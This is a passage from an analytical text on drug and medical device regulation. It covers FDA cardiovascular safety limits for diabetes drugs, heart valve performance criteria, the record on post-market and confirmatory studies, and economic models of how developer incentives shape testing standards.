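If a drug's true ratio is 1, a trial needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of an upper bound below 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of one below 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a pre-approval trial of the drug semaglutide, had a planned minimum of 122 events. The table shows how far earlier testing fell short for three drugs that the FDA was reviewing when the guidance came out.

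| Drug | Events in the original trials | Upper bound if both groups did equally well | Events in the later outcome trial | Upper bound if both groups did equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

The original trials also enrolled relatively healthy patients. Trials designed to meet the limits enrolled older and sicker patients, who have more cardiovascular events and are more like the people who will use the drug.

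This took large trials. The one for saxagliptin enrolled 16,492 people and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reports that the head of diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly thought the guidance might double the cost of a development programme. Takeda applied for approval of alogliptin before the guidance existed, and the FDA approved it about five years later, in 2013. Patients probably lost little from the delay, because a similar drug had been on sale since 2006.

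By 2018 companies had completed eight outcome trials under the guidance, and none found an increase in the events the guidance targeted. But the trials did find other harms. Patients taking saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often. The alogliptin trial found an increase of similar size that wasn't statistically significant. Patients taking canagliflozin had more amputations, although a trial of a related drug, empagliflozin, found no such increase. The limits didn't cover heart failure or amputations. Researchers detected these harms because the trials were large, long and carefully monitored.

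Some drugs turned out to prevent the events that the FDA feared they might cause. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* notes that the agency later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. The *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* describes how such results changed treatment guidelines. Discovering these benefits may be the requirement's most valuable result, although that was not its purpose. A value-of-information calculation in 2008 that considered only possible harm would have left out their value.

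A regulator using the expected-value rule would probably have approved most of these drugs on the early evidence, provided the developer could justify a prior with an average ratio near 1. Further trials would still have been very valuable. If a million people take a drug and 2% a year would have a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death without it, a ratio of 1.3 means 6,000 extra events a year and a ratio of 1.8 means 16,000. Doctors could continue to assign patients at random after approval, so Claxton and colleagues' framework would tend to favour approval with research. The FDA's two limits came close to that, since a drug had to meet a looser limit to enter the market and a stricter one in the trial afterwards. A regulator using minimax regret would instead have restricted sales until the second trial reported.

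If the FDA's later review was right, the upper-bound rule could also have kept out rosiglitazone even though it didn't cause heart attacks. The drug's pooled analysis had an upper bound of 1.98 for heart attacks, above both limits. Correcting the mistake would have required a larger trial.

### The FDA's 2020 proposal

In 2018 an FDA advisory panel voted to continue the outcome trials, with improvements. The agency chose a different course. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) draft withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed minimum amounts of testing instead of limits on the risk ratio:

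- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in the final phase of trials before approval;
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years;
- at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 older than 65 and 500 with moderate to severe kidney disease.

One patient can count towards several of these groups, but at least 1,200 patients should belong to one or more. The FDA could still ask a company to rule out a particular risk if earlier trials raised concerns.

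If 2% of patients a year have a cardiovascular event, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 80 events, and an equally large comparison group would add another 80. If the two groups had equal rates, the upper bound would be 1.36, which would meet the old limit for approval but not the stricter one that followed. The draft therefore mainly removes the second stage of evidence, unless something in the early trials prompts a further study.

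In 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, though the 2008 limits are no longer in force. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists new and revised drafts planned for the year, doesn't include a replacement.

Companies continue to run outcome trials, partly because proof of a benefit helps them sell a drug. They have less reason to pay for such a trial if they expect the drug to be merely harmless. BioPharm International (2026) reports on a trial with more than 13,000 participants that compared Eli Lilly's tirzepatide with dulaglutide, a drug already known to protect the heart. The rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was 8% lower with tirzepatide. BioSpace's *Lilly's Foundayo posts outstanding diabetes data possibly easing FDA safety concerns* reports 16% fewer cardiovascular events with another Lilly drug than with insulin, in a trial with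 more than 2,700 participants.

### Heart valves

The FDA introduced a different kind of limit for replacement heart valves in the early 1990s. Its objective performance criteria are reference rates, taken from studies of valves already in use, for known complications such as infection, blood clots and leaks around the valve. The one-sided 95% upper bound on a new valve's rate has to be below twice the reference rate. The manufacturer doesn't need a comparison group, so the study can be much smaller than a randomised trial.

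The usual requirement was 800 valve-years, for example 400 patients followed for two years. This suits complications with a reference rate of about 1.2% a year. Over 800 valve-years, a valve at that rate would have 9.6 cases on average, and one at twice the rate would have 19.2. A valve passes with up to 11 cases, which give an exact upper bound of 2.28% a year, but fails with 12, which put the bound just above the 2.4% limit. A valve at the reference rate has about a 74% chance of passing, and one at twice the rate has about a 3% chance.

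As valves and surgery improved, this test became harder to run. Later editions of ISO 5840, the international standard for heart valves, drew on newer studies and gave separate reference rates for the aortic and mitral positions, several of them lower than before. If the reference rate is 0.4% a year instead of 1.2%, a valve that matches it has only a 38% chance of passing after 800 valve-years. Restoring the original chance would take 2,400 valve-years. A regulator can demand the larger study, allow a higher multiple of the reference rate, or accept that more good valves will fail the test. For valves inserted through a blood vessel instead of by open surgery, companies ran large randomised trials comparing the new treatment directly with the alternative.

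The expected-value rule can be stricter or more lenient than this requirement. A valve with 11 infections in 800 valve-years would pass, although its estimated rate of 1.4% is slightly worse than the reference. Under the expected-value rule, an established valve would be preferable unless the new one had an offsetting advantage. A valve with 12 infections would fail even if it lasted much longer or spared patients from taking blood thinners, benefits that could justify the extra infections. Minimax regret would also depend on those benefits, because patients who don't get the new valve can usually have an existing one.

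That alternative also limits the harm from delay. A patient who needs a valve while the study runs can get an existing one, so the loss is only the difference between the new valve and the best one available. If the new valve is a modest improvement, waiting two years does little harm. The harm is greater for patients whom existing valves serve badly.

The requirement gives little protection against rare mechanical failures. Surgeons implanted the Björk–Shiley convexo-concave valve, on sale from 1979 to 1986, in about 86,000 people, and more than 600 of the valves later broke, often fatally. The valve predates the performance criteria, but they might not have exposed the fault. If valves break at a rate of one per 2,000 valve-years, there is a 67% chance that none will break in a study of 800 valve-years. Engineering tests that put a valve through hundreds of millions of cycles can find some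 such faults, but only if they reproduce the stresses inside the body.

### Products that were never developed

In all three cases, the developers went through with the required testing. A company that expects its drug to fail may abandon it before the trial, which is how the requirement is meant to work. Another may abandon a good drug because it can't afford the trial. Neither drug appears in the approval record, so the record can't show how much harm the requirement prevented or how many useful products it kept off the market.

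A simulation published in 2014 estimated that the December 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs would cause a net loss of 1.8 million life-years over 35 years, compared with an earlier draft from the same year. Delayed access accounted for 0.18 million of the lost life-years and fewer new drugs for 1.64 million, while less exposure to cardiovascular risk saved only 0.02 million.

About nine-tenths of the estimated loss therefore comes from drugs that would never be developed. The simulation assumed that research budgets stayed constant, so more spending on each drug meant fewer drugs. It was also published before any of the outcome trials had shown a cardiovascular benefit. If larger budgets or knowledge of those benefits made up for much of the lost research, the requirement could have produced a net gain. But Regier, Venkat and Close point out in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* that having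 fewer drugs is a real loss when a disease gets worse over time and often requires several treatments.

The FDA approved 13 new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after the guidance, but nobody knows how many it would have approved without the guidance. Eight trials found no increase in cardiovascular risk, but they don't prove that dangerous drugs are rare. Even if the eight drugs were independent draws from all those that companies might have developed, the upper bound on the share that raise cardiovascular risk would be 31%. The eight came from only three classes of drug, and their developers had chosen to continue with them, so the trials provide even less evidence about the drugs that companies abandoned.

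## Are doubts left open at approval settled afterwards?

The FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs allowed a company to start selling a drug before it had run its largest safety trial. Regulators also approve many other products on weaker evidence in return for a post-market study, which the company carries out after approval. This arrangement is defensible only if the company finishes the study and someone acts on the result.

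In the running example, there is a 5% chance that a missed condition raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, which is enough to give a year's full release an expected loss. Suppose the developer promises a study that will reveal the true rate, and will withdraw the product at once if the rate is above break-even. If the study would take six months, release is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 71% chance of finishing. For a three-month study, a 48% chance is enough. For an eight-month study, release has an expected loss even if the study is certain to finish.

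### The FDA's guidance on uncertainty about devices

FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains how the agency decides how much doubt to accept about a new device. The FDA still listed it as final guidance in August 2026. The agency considers:

- the probable benefits and risks, compared with those of existing treatments, and how good the evidence for those treatments is;
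- how serious the illness is, how much uncertainty patients will accept, and what they would gain from earlier access;
- whether the company could realistically collect more evidence before approval, which is hard for a rare disease;
- whether labelling or other controls would limit the harm;
- whether a later study could settle the doubt, and how likely the company is to finish it in a reasonable time;
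- the type of application, since the law requires less evidence for some devices than for others.

The guidance illustrates the tradeoff with a hypothetical device for a condition that resists existing treatment. The device should succeed in at least 70% of patients, and in the trial it succeeds in 74%. It passes if the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above 70%. The number of patients needed depends on the one-sided significance level, the largest chance of passing that the FDA will allow a device whose true success rate is exactly 70%. The first three columns of the table come from the guidance, and the other two follow from the same trial sizes.

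| Significance level | Patients needed | Post-market data required | Chance of passing if the true success rate is 65% | Highest rate still possible for a harm that no patient had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 535 | none | under 0.1% | 1 in 180 |
| 5% | 385 | a modest study | under 0.1% | 1 in 130 |
| 20% | 125 | substantial data, from a registry or similar source | 2% | 1 in 42 |

The FDA notes that these sample sizes don't account for statistical power. A device that truly succeeds in 74% of patients would have only about an even chance of passing each of the three trials. For a 90% chance, the company would need about 1,330 patients at the 2.5% level and 560 at the 20% level.

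A 20% level can be reasonable. Montazerhodjat and Lo's model gave an even looser level for pancreatic cancer drugs, without relying on later studies to catch the extra mistakes. But their calculation was about whether a drug works. In the FDA's example, the smaller trial also quadruples the highest rate of serious harm that can't be ruled out when no cases are seen, and the later study has to address that too.

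The consumer group CSPI (2018) objected that the draft could "further lower the already-too-low standards" for devices. The FDA says only rare circumstances would justify the loosest level in its examples. It also warns that patients have little reason to join a study of an approved device, because they can get the device without joining. If the later data are unlikely to arrive on time, the agency may demand more evidence before approval. Otherwise it can make a deadline a condition of approval, schedule a public meeting in advance to review the results, and withdraw the approval if the company doesn't provide the data.

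### The record for devices

Most required device studies eventually finish. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) covers 28 devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Eight to ten years after approval, companies had completed 25 of the 33 studies the agency required, or 76%. Of the other 171 studies, which companies or independent researchers ran by choice, 51% were complete. The requirement probably helped, though the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways. Of all 204 studies, only 75 had reported final results, a median of 5.1 years after they began.

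Larger counts give lower completion rates, partly because they include studies that had only recently started. *Medical Devices* (2015), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 313 studies that the FDA ordered between 2007 and early 2015. Companies had completed 20% of them and were still working on 72%. The FDA considered about a fifth of the unfinished studies behind schedule, and officials named slow enrolment as a key reason for delays. By 2021, companies had completed 47% of the 792 studies ordered since 1991, according to *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation* (Maor and Shoenfeld, 2024).

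Delays are common for breakthrough devices, for which the 2019 guidance most clearly accepts thinner evidence. Craven (2025) reports on a study by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues of 75 such devices. The FDA required post-market studies for only 30 of them. Of the 46 studies it required, 19 were late, although the devices had been on sale for an average of only 2.4 years. Companies had already recalled nine of the 75 devices.

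A completed study may still leave the doubt open. The Gray Sheet's *Postapproval Cardio Studies Challenged By Enrollment, Protocol Issues* found that more than a third of completed studies of heart devices had weak follow-up, problems with the protocol or bias. Good trials can considerably change how a device is judged. Rathi and colleagues found 22 published trials designed to show that a device was better than the alternative. Twelve did not, and two of those found the device worse.

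### Two implants that went wrong

DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR metal-on-metal hip implants in 2003. It recalled them in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. By then, registry data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed a replacement within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips. At that rate, more than 11,000 of the 93,000 patients would need a second operation. A study that followed 125 patients for five years could have detected this, but a one-year study could easily have missed it.

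In the United States, the FDA cleared the ASR total hip because of its similarity to earlier devices, without requiring a clinical trial. GAO reports that the agency ordered many studies of metal-on-metal hips in 2011, after safety concerns emerged. Australia's national registry of joint replacements had detected the ASR's high failure rate by 2008. DePuy stopped selling the implants there in December 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall. The registry produced the evidence years earlier than a new study would have, but DePuy was slow to act on it.

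In 2006 the FDA ended a 14-year restriction on silicone breast implants, on condition that the manufacturers, Allergan and Mentor, ran follow-up studies. Maor and Shoenfeld report that by 2011 both companies had admitted losing contact with many of the patients. In 2019 Allergan recalled its textured implants worldwide at the FDA's request because of their link to a rare lymphoma. A national breast implant registry now exists, but participation is voluntary and it leaves out cases found by doctors who aren't plastic surgeons.

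When studies stall, the FDA depends more on reports of individual failures. In a study of reports to the agency's device database, summarised by Physician's Weekly (2025), manufacturers filed 71% of reports within the required 30 days of learning of the event and 9% after more than 180 days. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid data. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. These figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported, so the true gaps are larger.

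### Confirmatory trials for drugs

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease on an early sign that it works, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA estimates that accelerated approval has given patients access to cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

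Companies have a fairly good record of completing confirmatory trials for drugs outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 86 such trials required between 1992 and 2018. Companies had fulfilled 80% of the requirements, and 5% were officially delayed. The median time from approval to completion was a little over three years. Nine trials, or 10%, failed to confirm that the drug worked.

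The record looks worse for other groups of approvals. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports that, as of January 2024, companies had fulfilled half of the requirements for further studies attached to 52 accelerated approvals, while 10% were late and 13% had not started. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* reports that companies were late with 40% of their obligations to the FDA and 61% of those to its European counterpart.

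A status of "on time" can also mislead, because the FDA may have moved the deadline. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* examines 30 approvals that had waited longer than the median 3.2 years for confirmation. It counts 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only under a revised schedule.

Completing the trial does not always answer the original question either. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs with accelerated approval. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used another stand-in, such as tumour growth, as its main measure instead of a direct outcome such as survival. Completion rates therefore overstate how often doubts were settled.

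How much delay matters depends on how many of the drugs don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that early approval brings every working drug forward by 3.1 years, and that a failed drug does as much harm in a year as a working one does good. If one approved drug in ten fails, the failures could stay on sale for 28 years before their harm cancelled the gain. If one in three fails, that falls to about six years, and if half fail, to 3.1 years. Slow follow-up is tolerable when the early sign reliably predicts benefit, and much more harmful when it doesn't. For many drugs, nobody knows whether the early sign is reliable until the trial results are in.

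### After a trial fails

A failed trial doesn't by itself remove a drug from the market. Eight of the non-cancer uses had a failed confirmatory trial, and three of these later won full approval based on other trials. The FDA records show only one withdrawal because of a failed trial, that of the antibiotic dalfopristin/quinupristin, more than 11 years after approval.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, had a similar history. The FDA approved it in February 2011, and its confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The manufacturer contested the agency's proposal to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

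Withdrawal can be much faster when the company cooperates. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a drug that won accelerated approval in June 2020. In June 2026 its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced trial results showing that patients on the drug had lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. Jazz agreed to give up the approval for previously treated patients, and the FDA withdrew it on September 30, less than four months after the announcement. Most of the delay came from waiting for the trial. The drug had the advantage of causing fewer severe side effects than chemotherapy, but it had been on sale for more than six years without evidence that it extended life.

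Ordinary approvals can have the same problem. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts argued against approval, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by the fall of 2025. Even if none of the 21 developed a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 13%, compared with 1% if none of 300 did. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the approval.

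### The 2022 reform law

Many confirmatory trials ran late because they started late. An NPR analysis in OPB's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found that 42% of the outstanding trials had taken more than a year to begin or hadn't begun at all. Nineteen had still not started three years or more after approval, including four that had not started after more than ten years.

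Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, the law lets the FDA set conditions for confirmatory trials and require a trial to be underway before approval or within a set time afterwards. It also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company doesn't pursue its study diligently. But a commentator in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) points out that the powers are mostly discretionary.

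The agency has since said it generally intends to use the most important one by requiring a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). The policy comes from FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which was still a draft in May 2026.

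It is too early to tell how much the law has achieved. Two other cancer drugs, Xpovio and Tazverik, lost approved uses in the first half of 2026, but withdrawals were already increasing before the law passed. IntuitionLabs reports government inspectors' finding that the FDA or companies had withdrawn 13% of accelerated approvals by May 2022, with half of those withdrawals since January 2021. Among the breakthrough drugs, some of the trials that hadn't started by January 2024 were for approvals granted after the law passed. A fair test would compare how long trials take for drugs approved before and after the FDA began to require an early start, but most of the later trials haven't had time to finish.

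### Fewer trials before approval

The 2025 draft asks for more work before accelerated approval, but other changes have meant less work before approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the studies behind every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies supporting an approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. In 2024 more than two-thirds of new drugs relied on a single study, according to KFF Health News (2026). A December 2026 column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, described one trial as the agency's approval standard.

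If each trial uses the usual 2.5% significance level, an ineffective drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. A single large trial with a stricter level could also reduce the chance to 1 in 1,600. But it would protect less against a flaw in the trial itself, such as an unusual group of patients, because a second trial run by different doctors might not share the flaw. A single trial may also expose fewer patients to the drug, so higher rates of rare side effects can't be ruled out.

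Many approvals based on indirect evidence do not automatically require confirmation of the benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on stand-in measures. Counting only accelerated approvals therefore understates how many doubts remain open.

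When the evidence before approval is weaker, post-market studies are more valuable, but the regulator needs enough staff to follow up on them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before. Hilzenrath's analysis of FDA data found hundreds of post-market studies behind schedule.

### What made follow-up more likely to work

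The strongest case is for starting the trial before approval. This removes the delay that NPR found in many trials, and it lets the company enrol patients while the study is the main way to get the drug. But patients may leave once they can get the drug elsewhere, and a trial that has started can still run late. The evidence that starting early helps is also indirect, since companies that start early may be the ones most likely to finish anyway.

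Deadlines have done little on their own. US law requires companies to study many new drugs in children, and *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that they completed fewer than a quarter of these studies by the original due date. After ten years, they had completed less than 60%. Trials in children are unusually hard to run, but companies also risk little by missing deadlines. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* concludes that regulators in Europe and the United States rarely use their legal powers against late companies. In Canada, 25 drugs had been on sale under conditional approval for at least four years by May 2022 without their makers meeting the conditions, according to *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy*.

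Registries work best when they cover nearly every patient and the failure is easy to recognise, as with a hip implant that has to be replaced. They make enrolment easier because nobody has to volunteer for a separate study. They are much less useful for deciding whether a cancer drug adds two months of life, since patients who receive it may differ from those who don't. Finding that out usually requires a randomised trial.

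Companies also finish more studies when finishing is feasible and benefits them, for example through full approval or a new claim on the label. A study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, reported by RAPS, had more favourable results than most. Of 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, 59 had post-market obligations that the study covered, and companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of those drugs. The result shows that follow-up can work, but it covers a minority of approvals, and the record remains poor for breakthrough devices and studies in children.

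The main weakness in all these arrangements is that sales continue by default while the study is missing. The FDA has to build a case for withdrawal, usually without the data that the study would have supplied. Under Manski's time-limited licences, permission to sell would instead run out unless the company produced new results. A company would then lose money by enrolling slowly, but patients who benefit from the drug could lose access to it if an honest study took longer than planned.

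## What happens when the developer produces the estimate

A company that delays a post-market study can keep selling its product during the delay. Financial interests also affect the evidence available before approval. The developer decides what to test and when to stop, usually knows more about the product than the regulator does, and profits only if the regulator approves it. The five decision rules take the test results as given, so none of them accounts for how the developer's interests affect those results.

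### Making bad products unprofitable to test

A 95% standard gives a bad product at most a 5% chance of passing. A developer who knows that its product is bad may still take that chance if the profit is large enough. Testing loses money on average when

chance of a false pass × profit from approval < cost of the trial

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, argues that the regulator should set the significance level below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval, so that testing a bad product loses money on average. Developers of bad products would then have no reason to apply, which would solve the problem described earlier, where 900 of 1,000 submitted products were bad and nearly half of the approved ones did more harm than good.

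In the running example, suppose each test costs the developer $2, so the 60,000-test plan costs $120,000. The table is for a developer who knows its product fails at the break-even rate of 1 in 20,000. A worse product would be even less likely to pass.

| Profit from approval | Average result of trying the 60,000-test plan | Clean tests needed to deter this developer | Chance of a false pass with that many tests | Chance that a product failing once in 100,000 uses passes |
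|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | loss of $70,000 | 47,200 | 9.4% | 62% |
| $10 million | gain of $380,000 | 82,200 | 1.6% | 44% |
| $100 million | gain of $4.9 million | 120,600 | 0.24% | 30% |

Larger profits call for a stricter level, which rejects more good products. A regulator that must keep the 5% level could charge an application fee instead. With $10 million at stake, a fee of about $380,000 would remove the gain from testing a bad product. A developer with a good product would still apply, since its 55% chance of passing would be worth $5.5 million.

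Tetenov calculates a deterrent level of about 15% for an average drug by dividing the $119.2 million cost of the final trials by $802 million of profit (*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, lecture slides, 2017). For the top tenth of drugs, which sell 5.5 times as much as the average, the level falls to 2.7%. The profit figure is estimated from average research spending, and both costs and profits vary widely between drugs.

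The argument also lets a maximin regulator use trial data. A regulator who applies maximin to a whole test plan normally keeps the status quo whatever the results, because a bad product might pass. If bad products never enter the trial, the worst case is zero and the regulator can approve what passes. In an earlier paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov notes that caution alone is a poor explanation for the usual 5% level, because under minimax regret the regulator would have to weigh losses from bad approvals 102 times as heavily as losses from wrong refusals.

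A regulator with a prior would choose a somewhat looser level than full deterrence requires, letting in a few slightly bad products to pass more good ones. But the prior is hard to form because nobody sees the products that existing rules already deter.

Tetenov assumes that the developer pays for the whole trial before seeing any results, but a software developer can stop testing at the first failure. The break-even product would then use only about 19,000 tests on average, costing $38,000, so a 5% chance of $1 million would be worth taking. For the same reason, deterring a developer with $10 million at stake would take about 110,500 tests instead of 82,200.

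### Tying profits to the evidence

In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to the FDA's standards. They assume the final trials cost $50 million and calculate what a company could expect from testing a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Average result if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
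|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | loss of $49 million | loss of $44 million | gain of $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | loss of $45 million | zero | gain of $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | loss of $1 million | gain of $444 million | gain of $4.9 billion |

At the same cost, a company could profit on average from testing a placebo in a single trial at the usual 2.5% level if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At the 27.9% level that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for pancreatic cancer, approval would only have to be worth more than $179 million. Bates and colleagues object that such calculations leave out how a looser standard affects what companies submit.

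Companies seldom know that a drug is worthless, and lawsuits, insurers and reputation also discourage them from selling one. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned candidates they could test if the odds were good enough.

They propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a licence to earn profit up to a limit that rises with the strength of the evidence. The limit must be low enough that a bad product's licence is worth, on average, no more than its trial costs. In the running example, a developer could pay $120,000 for 60,000 tests and receive a licence to earn $2.4 million if none failed. A break-even product has a 5% chance of passing, so its licence is worth $120,000 on average and its developer gains nothing. After 120,000 clean tests costing $240,000, the limit could be about $97 million, because a false pass would be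 so much less likely. The regulator doesn't need to know how much the product could earn, since developers who expect large profits will choose to gather more evidence.

Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts of this kind give the best worst-case result to a regulator who has no idea how many bad products exist. The FDA has no power to cap a drug's profits, so using these contracts would require a new law.

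### Testing as persuasion

The deterrence argument assumes that the developer already knows whether its product is good. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) instead studies a case in which the developer and the regulator start with the same beliefs and both see every test result. The developer pays for each test and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator pays nothing for tests, gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one. Both prefer an earlier decision.

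Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 100,000, for a gain of $8 million a year, or 1 in 10,000, for a loss of $10 million. Approval breaks even when the probability q of the lower rate satisfies

8q − 10(1 − q) = 0

or q = 56%. If the regulator must answer a single take-it-or-leave-it request, the developer tests until q reaches 56% and then applies. More tests could only hurt its chances. If q starts at 30% and tests cost almost nothing, the developer succeeds 54% of the time, and 44% of the approved products are bad. The regulator gains nothing on average, although full information would have been worth $2.4 million to it.

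The result changes if the regulator can ask for more evidence, and again if it can bind itself to a standard in advance.

| Arrangement | Evidence needed for approval | When the developer gives up after bad results | US drug regulation it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes one request, and the regulator has no binding standard | lowest | latest | early 20th century |
| The regulator can always ask for more | highest | earliest | after 1938 |
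| The regulator commits to a standard | in between | in between | after 1962 |

A regulator that can always ask for more evidence keeps asking, because the developer pays for the tests. The developer expects this and abandons the product sooner when early results are poor, including some products that further tests would have shown to be good. If the regulator promises in advance to accept less evidence, the developer has a reason to keep testing. Henry and Ottaviani show that this promise leaves both sides better off.

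If tests were free and delay did no harm, a binding standard would also be best for society. When research is expensive or delay does harm, letting the developer make its single request can be better, because the developer gives up on fewer good products and approval comes sooner. This ranking counts the developer's profit as a benefit to society, with the same weight as patients' gains. It also assumes that everyone knows how much harm a bad product would do.

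Tetenov's model favours strictness when profits are high, while Henry and Ottaviani find a reason to be less strict. The two are compatible, because strictness is valuable when developers have many bad products and know which ones they are, but harmful when developers are as uncertain as the regulator and a demanding standard would stop them from finding out whether a product is bad.

### Partial approval as payment for a trial

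A regulator can also encourage testing by allowing some sales while the trial runs. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, model a company that knows what its final trial will cost, while the regulator knows only a range. The regulator offers early access to a share of the market and announces how effective the drug must prove to be for final approval. The company accepts if its trial costs less than

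profit from early sales + later profit × chance of final approval

Suppose later sales would bring $40 million, the chance of final approval is 50%, and early sales to the whole market would bring $20 million. Without early sales, the company runs the trial only if it costs less than $20 million. Early sales to half the market raise that limit to $30 million, and early sales to the whole market raise it to $40 million. If the regulator is confident that the trial costs less than $30 million, access to half the market is enough to get the trial run, and wider access would expose more patients to a doubtful drug without producing more evidence. Lowering the final standard until the chance of approval was 75% would also raise the limit to $30 million, but some of the extra approvals would go to drugs that weren't worth their price.

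Manski argues for partial approval, which would limit a drug's sales because nobody knows whether it works. Xu and colleagues say uncertainty alone isn't a good enough reason to limit sales. In their model, the right share depends on how much revenue the company needs to keep going.

The model is calibrated to the cancer drug avelumab, with trial costs between $98 million and $631 million. For one assumed level of effectiveness, the expected benefit to society is $187 million with neither a lower final standard nor early sales, $231 million with the lower standard alone, and $270 million with early sales alone. Using both adds almost nothing to the benefit of early sales alone. Multiplying the $83 million gain from early sales by the 79 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2015 and 2024 gives more than $6 billion a decade. That total assumes the other 78 drugs resemble avelumab,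 which is a strong assumption to base on one example.

The model also gives a best withdrawal rate of 23% for drugs whose early use is expected to break even, close to the 22% that one study found for cancer drugs. On this view, some withdrawals are a sign that the regulator is taking reasonable chances. But the calculation assumes that trials finish on schedule, and many have not. It also assumes that side effects are known before the offer. In the calibration, a useless drug costs society its price of $86 a dose and does no other harm.

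### Blame for approvals and refusals

Regulators have interests of their own. Deaths from an approved product are easier to trace than deaths from refusing one, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame would be too cautious.

Some evidence for this comes from the period after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. California Healthline's *Federal Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Rx Drugs* reports that the FDA approved 61% of new drug applications up to mid-August of one year, down from 73% in the same period the year before. According to KFF Health News' *Experts Say FDA More Cautious in Approving New Drugs*, company executives and analysts also thought the agency had become more cautious, which it denied. A fall in a single year could reflect weaker applications, and greater caution might have been a sensible response to what Vioxx revealed.

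Approved drugs run into safety problems often enough to worry a regulator. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a study in which 71 of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 were later withdrawn or received a severe warning or safety announcement. Most drugs with a new warning may still have deserved approval, but critics can cite each one, while no one can compile a similar list of useful drugs that the FDA refused.

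Delay can also become visible, as it did when a 1992 law gave the FDA deadlines for its reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared approval dates with later safety problems and found that approvals bunched just before the deadline and that drugs approved then had more problems afterwards. AIDS activists had a similar effect by making the people waiting for drugs hard to ignore.

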